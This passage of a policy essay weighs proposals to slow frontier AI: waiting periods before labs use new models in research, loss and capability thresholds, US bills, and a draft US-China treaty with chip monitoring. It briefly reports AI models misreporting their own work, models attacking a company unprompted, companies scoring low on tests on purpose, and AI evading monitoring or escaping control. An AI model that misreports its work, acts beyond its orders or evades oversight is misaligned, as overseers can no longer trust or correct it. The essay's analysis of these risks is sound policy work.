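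Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated the effect of the United States adopting the 60- to 90-day wait in January 2027 and applying it to every improvement. AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all office work about 3.5 to five months later. A 14-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in Lifland's model, because research continues in the meantime. All of these estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

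Bostrom's model gives a rough estimate of the delay's benefit. If safety research removes half of the remaining risk each year, an extra 3.5 to five months would remove 18 to 25% of it, cutting a 20% chance of disaster to about 15 or 16%. This is a large reduction for a short delay, but most of the risk would remain.

The wait would also give evaluators time to study a model before it influences its successor. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was not honest about its own work. Such a model could do damage as a researcher even if no customer used it, for instance by misreporting an experiment that its successor's training depended on.

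### Which models would have to wait?

A law that applies to "significantly greater capabilities" needs a way to measure them. Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so a lower loss is better. Each company would commit not to go below a certain loss until people could understand and monitor AI to an agreed standard. OpenAI also published its own loss figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the company for giving away information that could help competitors. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated from the figures that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before.

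Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures in return but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a basis for a limit. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write programs and solve problems. Several OpenAI models illustrate this drawback. The figures come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), and the scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

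| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. It might also have pushed companies to improve their models through heavier reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. A limit on training compute could also miss powerful models, since most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 calculations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

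Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measurements: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This suits the waiting rule better because the third measurement is directly about the danger, but that measurement is also the hardest to make. Even after eleven weeks of access, METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the relevant capabilities were getting harder to measure.

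Companies could also game any of these measures. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the deliberately silly example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its measured loss would be infinite, so it would comply with any limit. They expect auditors to catch such obvious tricks, and they still think a limit on loss would be better than none.

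Capability scores have a different weakness. Companies now try to score as high as possible, but if a high score triggered a wait, they would have a reason to score low on the official test. They could also split one large improvement into several small ones. If a gain of three points triggered the wait, a company that improved its model by two points at a time would avoid it unless the regulator compared each model with the last one that had triggered a wait.

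### Catching a company that does not wait

Deciding what a model may not do during the wait is also difficult. As Amodei acknowledges, AI companies have used models for years to filter data and make chips run more efficiently, and nobody considers that dangerous. The same programming task might improve a product today and a training run next month. The rule therefore depends on the purpose of the work, a weakness it shares with the Biological Weapons Convention.

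The simplest solution would be to forbid all internal use during the wait except safety testing. An evaluator would then only need to check the company's records of who had run the model. The company would lose more, since its programmers could not use their best tool, but cheating would be easier to prove. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies devote to AI research. Evaluators would then need to see how a company divides its computers between different kinds of work.

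Anthropic has published figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic stopped the check before METR had reached a conclusion. A rule that depends on such checks must prevent the company from cancelling them.

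### A voluntary accord and three bills

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It mentions possible future laws only vaguely. It relies on the companies to police themselves, with no legal penalties, and does not ask them to slow down. Amodei signed but called it only "a start".

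No federal law fills the gap. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published in Transformer, compares the three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
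| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

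The SAFE AI Act's power to limit growth goes further than a waiting period, which restricts only one way of making progress. An agency with this power could cap progress itself, for example at seven points a year on an agreed index, and revise the cap as evidence came in, much like Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit. The agency would still need a measure that companies could not easily game.

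The draft's biggest problem is timing, because most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, after another 21 points of progress at the older pace. Mowshowitz quotes one extrapolation in which AI is close to fully automating Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. If that is right, the limit would come too late. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, according to Parekh's *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), but Trump can veto what they pass, and his administration has so far preferred self-regulation.

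### Who benefits from the rules?

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The charge is plausible for audits and risk assessments, because Anthropic already does much of what it wants the law to require, and compliance takes a bigger share of a small company's budget. It is less plausible for the waiting period, which mainly restricts whoever has the strongest new model and gives everyone else time to catch up. But investors did not seem to expect much harm to Anthropic, whose shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, as Parekh reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026).

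Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the company that is winning the race design the rules. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose large fines. Without a mandate and fines, he expects evaluators to end up like the accountants at Arthur Andersen, who failed to stop fraud at the energy company Enron. He also predicts that evaluators who earn a fraction of what Anthropic pays its staff will eventually apply for jobs there.

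METR's work at Anthropic partly supports Karpf's objection. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with the company and received an offer, but declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Yet it told the public about the redactions and said Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold. So voluntary evaluators can publish unwelcome findings, but they can't compel a company to act on them. Amodei's November plan addresses part of Karpf's objection, because it would legally require access and let the government block a model.

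### Is slowing down together illegal?

Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers would get less for their money. On 18 September, within about a week of Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

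Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The suit may fail, since several executives publicly praising the same idea is not obviously an agreement. But it still gives company lawyers a reason to discourage private talks about pace. A limit imposed by Congress would largely avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made a deal with one another. This is a good argument for the November plan over the second step of the September plan.

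### Too little, or too much?

Other critics think the proposals barely slow anything. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that if control of AI were six model generations away, Anthropic's 14-day wait would provide at most 84 extra days. The same calculation for the 60- to 90-day wait gives 12 to 18 months. That is much more than Lifland's estimate, mainly because Häggström generously assumes that no progress happens during a wait. He compares the situation to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the driver has to stop rather than just slow down. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

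Amodei rejects a halt, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland takes a middle position. He and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. They would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they safely could. They think making superintelligence safe will take many years. If they are right, a delay of a few months is useful mainly as practice and to allow more time for negotiations.

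People who worry about losing ground to China object that even a few months may be too many. A Chinese model took about eight months to nearly match Mythos at hacking, and on that measure Lifland's 3.5 to five months would use up roughly half the American lead. Amodei answers that the lead is big enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to slow China, such as tighter controls on chip exports. This is a fair answer for a wait of 60 to 90 days but not for the many years Lifland wants, which is why he considers an agreement with China necessary.

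Unused advances can also build up under a rule. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies may keep discovering better methods they aren't allowed to use, then advance very quickly when the limit ends, or that someone who doesn't follow the limit may steal the methods. In their view, this makes a limit harmful only if the later rush does more damage than the earlier delay prevented. Fewer advances would build up under a waiting period than under a long ban, because each model becomes available for research after two or three months.

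### The five tests

The proposals easily pass the test of temptation, since a company that uses its best model for research gets its next model sooner. A waiting period would restrict an ability companies already have. A ban on only fully automatic self-improvement would currently require no sacrifice, because companies can't do that yet. The same was true of the guideline on self-replicating nanomachines that Kurzweil endorsed.

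Anthropic chose to accept a 14-day wait because of the danger, but it calls the wait an experiment and does not promise to adopt the longer one alone. Whether the wait would last is unknown. The pressure to skip it would be greatest when a new model offered the biggest advantage, and Anthropic has already withdrawn one promise to pause when its rivals did not do the same. Under a law that covered every American company, Anthropic could no longer use American rivals as an excuse, but it could still point to foreign ones.

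A 60- to 90-day wait looks beneficial on balance for the United States. If the sceptics are right that AI adds little to AI research, companies lose little by waiting. If METR is right, companies lose more, but the wait gives safety researchers months they would not otherwise have. The wait could still do more harm than good if lawmakers treated it as a substitute for stronger limits, or if companies learned to evade it while the public believed they were complying.

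## An agreement between the United States and China

None of the bills before Congress would bind a Chinese company, so a slowdown that lasts for years needs China's consent. The two governments have started to discuss AI, but so far they have agreed only on measures that require them to give up little.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side gains from keeping this promise even if the other breaks it, because a computer that mistakes a false alarm for an attack could start a war that destroys its own country.

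The main exception is a country that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they give an order. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as "dead hand", to retaliate in that case. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite this system as a reason to doubt that every nuclear power would keep people in charge. They think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

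No outsider can check whether the two countries are keeping the promise. Launch systems are among a government's most closely guarded secrets, and an inspector who saw an officer at a console still wouldn't know whether the officer ever overruled the computer. The statement can hold without inspections as long as neither side wants to break it, but for the same reason it is little evidence that the two countries could keep a promise that went against their interests.

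Donald Trump and Xi went a little further in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This promise is harder to keep, because a drone that waits for a person's approval may lose to one that doesn't. Its scope depends on what counts as "major", which Bessent did not define.

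### A channel for accidents

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likens the channel to the nuclear hotline. In its text, the US government calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, but only because Trump prefers that name for all AI.

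Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In July, OpenAI's models attacked another company without being told to. If a model did the same to a Chinese electricity company, officials in Beijing might think the US government had ordered it. A quick warning could stop them from retaliating.

However, public statements don't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also works only if a government is willing to report its own embarrassing accidents, and governments sometimes hide them, as Soviet officials did when they blamed bad meat for the outbreak after anthrax escaped at Sverdlovsk.

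Bessent said in a speech that the two governments also expect to share methods of testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). None of this limits what anyone may build. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### What Chinese officials and researchers say

In Washington, Xi said the two countries should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). According to China's account of the talks, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), he also proposed working together to prevent the misuse of AI. He called for human control again in Shenzhen, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump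 rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Some Chinese researchers are hopeful. After Trump's trip to Beijing in May, a Fudan University analysis (2026) called the long-term outlook for working together on AI "promising". Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, described the working-level and military talks agreed in September as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

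None of these statements includes an offer to hold back a capability. "Human control" could mean banning superintelligence, or building it and putting a Party official in charge. Xi also has a reason to sound cautious that is unrelated to safety, since a limit on the most advanced AI would restrict the leading country most.

Still, Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the American fear that a rival will build it anyway may be partly mistaken, and the easiest way to find out is to propose a limit and see how China responds. Nobody in the US government has proposed one. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department instead tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

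### The fullest proposal

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that would go much further. It would stop progress toward superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which the researchers think could take decades.

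The United States and China would lead the agreement through a small executive council, which other powerful countries could join later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused, some third country would probably catch up in a couple of years, so an agreement between just the two would not last. The treaty therefore has to cover nearly every country, and Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to bring in the rest with security guarantees, access to computing and, if necessary, sanctions.

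The draft is based on training compute, as are most proposed AI treaties, according to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). The table compares the draft's two thresholds with a larger training run. The table assumes that an H100, a common AI chip, performs 10^15 useful calculations a second and costs about $31,000.

| Training compute | Rule | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Cost of the chips |
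|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | Free to all | 1 or 2 | Under $100,000 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring | Up to 116 | Up to $3.6 million |
| 10^26 | Banned, like everything above 10^24 | 11,600 | $360 million |

The ban covers models well below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the maximum training compute permitted. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low on purpose, because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous and a limit set too high could be fatal.

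A limit on training would not work if people could train in secret, so most of the draft concerns chips. Police and intelligence agencies would find existing chips and move them into monitored data centres. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, which is practical because very few factories can make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside the monitored sites.

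Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 calculations and two centuries to reach 10^26, so the treaty could leave small companies and universities alone. But the same chips would pass 10^22 in about a week. For runs just above the lower threshold, compliance with the approval rule would depend mostly on honesty.

The treaty would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or helps people evade the monitoring. Companies could still run existing models, sell access to them, and develop AI for particular uses, such as self-driving cars. Most AI users would therefore keep what they have but lose future improvements.

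### How anyone would notice a breach

The table shows why satellites, which were enough to verify the 1972 treaty on missile defences, would not be enough here. A training run a little over the limit needs about 120 chips, which fit in an ordinary office building. Even 11,600 chips would use only about as much electricity as a large factory.

Scher and colleagues instead rely on several imperfect checks. Sales records could show that chips left a factory and never reached a monitored site. Intelligence agencies could look for unexplained electricity use, and any member could demand to inspect a suspicious building. Inside the monitored data centres, inspectors with physical access to the chips would check whether they were running a finished model or training a new one. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do some of this checking.

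Forbidden research is harder to detect, since it may need only a few people and a whiteboard. But probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide are good enough at it to matter. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and watch for leading researchers who stop publishing and disappear. Inspectors would also compare the permitted training runs with a list of approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

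The checks on chips are more convincing than the checks on people. The people who worked on the Soviet germ weapons programme kept it largely hidden for years, even though it was huge. A secret AI project couldn't grow its chips from a sample, as a biologist can grow anthrax.

Small breaches would also matter less than large ones. A country that hid 100 chips could barely exceed the limit, while one that hid 10,000 could train a model close to the frontier. So inspectors could miss quite a lot at first without the treaty failing.

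### Why the ceiling has to keep falling

That margin shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, after two years a fixed threshold would allow models that once needed 36 times as much compute. A model that once took sixteen chips two years to train would then take them 20 days.

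*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports other estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. Peter Barnett, who wrote it, also helped write the draft treaty. He is a different person from the Barnett at the company Mechanize, who considers technology impossible to stop.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10^24 run is worth after two years | Time until it is worth 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
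| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 years |

If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, the members would have to lower the ban's threshold to 10^22 operations within about two and a half years to keep blocking the same models. The ban would then cover training runs that one or two chips can finish in a few months. A few years later, inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

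This is why they propose restricting research. If efficiency stopped improving, the threshold could stay where it was. They dislike restricting research and say it is normally a bad idea, but a treaty that limited only computing power would need constant renegotiation and would eventually fail. It might fail suddenly, because progress is uneven. By one estimate, the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute sevenfold in a single step.

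### The closing window

Barnett asks whether governments will still be able to stop AI if they decide to in a few years. He argues that the option is worth keeping and that several developments could destroy it, but he doesn't assume that governments should use it.

Some of these developments would make chips harder to find. Smugglers leave no records, and governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips. Most AI computing power is still in a few large data centres, but the number of chips elsewhere is growing. Companies are learning to train one model across many distant sites, each of which might be small enough to escape monitoring.

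Other changes would be nearly impossible to reverse. Nobody can make researchers forget a more efficient training method. Two governments can watch each other cut up a missile, but they have no similar way to confirm that a model, such as a superintelligence, has been deleted. Training leaves many copies, and the largest public models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

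For this reason Barnett wants governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The draft treaty would leave sixteen H100s unmonitored. Together they have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold one of the largest public models, so they could run such a model even if it were dangerous.

Part of the opportunity for an agreement may already have passed. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a harmful successor, and METR's study of Anthropic suggests that current models are at least approaching that point. The 2025 draft lets everyone keep running existing models because they were not thought dangerous at the time. A version written today would probably also have to limit the use of current models in AI research, which requires far more intrusive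 monitoring.

Barnett admits that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and he concludes that governments should act early. Taken alone, that reasoning could justify almost any restriction at any time. But what he recommends is fairly cheap:

- Find out where the chips are, and require new ones to report their location.
- Steer small customers toward renting computing power, so that the chips stay in large data centres.
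- Keep the equipment for making chips in few hands.
- Pay for research on monitoring that could withstand a hostile government.
- Require AI companies to report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and stocks of chips.

None of these stops anyone from developing AI, and several would help a government that only wanted to enforce ordinary safety rules.

One of them may conflict with current American policy. Export controls keep advanced chips out of China, but Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies are ordering few of the chips they may still buy, because they are trying to build their own supply chain. He thinks they are many years behind. If they succeed, though, inspectors will have to watch two supply chains, one of them entirely under Chinese control.

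### Secret programmes and unscrupulous rivals

The most common objection to an agreement is that China or the Americans would cheat. Cheating would be hardest to rule out at military sites, because each government would have to show that its secret data centres contain no forbidden project. Barnett's best precedent is the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But START inspectors were counting missiles, while an AI inspector would have to learn something about what a secret computer was doing. Governments could avoid this by switching some machines off and letting the other side confirm that they had no power, though they would lose the use of those machines.

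Whether imperfect inspections are good enough depends on how great the leaders believe the danger is. In a stag hunt, where each government prefers to hold back if its rival does, inspections only have to convince each one that the other is probably holding back. If a government thinks the danger is slight, inspections would be useful only if they were backed by penalties larger than what it could gain by breaking the agreement.

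The treaty's last resort against a country that refused to comply would be to disrupt its AI projects, which Barnett accepts might require military force in extreme cases. This threat is believable against a small state, but carrying it out against China or the United States would risk nuclear war. In practice, the two leading members would therefore enforce the treaty on other countries but not on each other.

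Critics also complain that limits reward whoever has the fewest scruples. This is true of a unilateral limit, which is why Scher and colleagues reject one. Under their treaty the United States would still give up its technological lead, as they acknowledge. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins", and a president who thinks so is unlikely to consider that a fair trade.

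### Power in the hands of the enforcers

An organisation that could locate every chip, approve training runs and question researchers would have great power, which governments could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that having no treaty would be worse, because they expect a private company would then build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history.

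That reply works only for someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone who thinks it is distant or impossible will see a surveillance system that prevents nothing. The draft also gives two governments control over a technology that other countries want, and India or France might reasonably ask why they should trust either of them. Limiting inspectors to large stocks of chips would reduce the danger of surveillance. The restrictions on research are more worrying, because a government could use them to watch scientists it dislikes.

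### What happens when it ends

A limit can also make a later violation more dangerous. The draft allows factories to keep making AI chips, so the world's stock would grow while the permitted training runs stayed small. A country that expelled the inspectors could then, with 100,000 H100s, complete a run of 10^26 calculations in under 12 days, probably before other governments had agreed on sanctions.

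Scher and colleagues considered having the chips destroyed, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. The restrictions on research make it less dangerous if a country suddenly breaks out of the agreement, since it would have plenty of chips but old methods. These restrictions would need to end gradually. The draft suggests lifting the limits only after years of demonstrated success in safety research, and perhaps letting one internationally monitored project go first.

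### Defence instead of limits

Some people would rather use AI to strengthen society's defences than stop AI progress. They would build better vaccines and more secure software so that dangerous capabilities do less harm when they arrive. Anthropic provided a small example of how this can work when it offered its Mythos model only to cyber defenders for some months.

Scher and colleagues favour such work but doubt it would be enough. Some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, may always require fewer resources than defending against them. Even where defence wins in the end, attackers may have the advantage until the world's software has been repaired. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody has thought to defend against.

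Their argument about weapons is plausible but speculative. A simpler problem is that vaccines and secure software mainly protect people from other people, and would do much less against a superintelligence that had escaped control. The two approaches are compatible anyway, because the treaty would let defenders keep using existing models and give them more time to prepare.

### Reassuring a rival

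If the United States keeps its lead in AI without a treaty, China may fear that a United States with superintelligence would threaten its survival, and might attack while it still could. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States could lower that risk by convincing its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. This kind of restraint limits how a country uses powerful AI but doesn't require it to develop AI more slowly.

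Promises alone are weak assurance. If attacking a rival would gain the United States 5 units of advantage today, and breaking a promise not to attack would lose it 10 through damage to its reputation, the promise is believable. But if superintelligence raised the gain to 500, the same loss would no longer deter an attack. Intentions can also change, and a Chinese planner has to consider who might be US president in ten years.

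In their paper, Patell and Guest therefore look for measures that would make an attack difficult even for a government that wanted one. The United States could train its models to respect other countries' sovereignty, or change its internal procedures so that no small group could order such an attack. More speculative methods would remove the option. Patell and Guest concede that it may be impossible to reassure China completely if China is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power and intends to use it.

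Real governments are less certain than that, and a modest gain in confidence might be enough to prevent a war. But even sincere reassurance can fail. When the United States gave up germ weapons, Soviet officials thought it was a trick. Measures that Chinese experts could examine for themselves would be more persuasive than speeches. Reassurance also wouldn't help if an AI's own makers could not control it, so it can supplement a limit on development but can't replace one.

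### The five tests

The nuclear-launch statement was a deliberate choice, and it passes the test of ability because a government could automate a launch today. It is a weak example of resisting temptation, since few generals want to let a computer make the decision. It has lasted two years and survived a change of American president, although nobody would know if either side had broken it. Its net benefit is almost certainly positive because it has almost no downside.

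By contrast, the draft treaty would easily pass the tests of temptation and ability, since both countries badly want better AI and are already building it. But no government has chosen it, and Scher and colleagues say the political will does not exist. They would begin with small steps, such as exchanging information, and the new incident channel could be one. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December 2026.

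We can only guess how long an agreement between the United States and China would last. Like the treaty on missile defences, it would hold only as long as both leading powers found it worthwhile, and breaking it would become more tempting as chips accumulated.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies the treaty. But that risk may not justify a halt of decades if only people now alive count. About 62 million people die each year, and Bostrom's model assumes that a successful superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths. On that assumption, halving a 10% risk would save about 400 million of the people now alive, on average, but a delay of more than six or seven years would lead to more deaths than that. A much longer halt is justified if the risk is far higher than 10%, if superintelligence would save far fewer lives than Bostrom assumes, or if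 future generations count as well.
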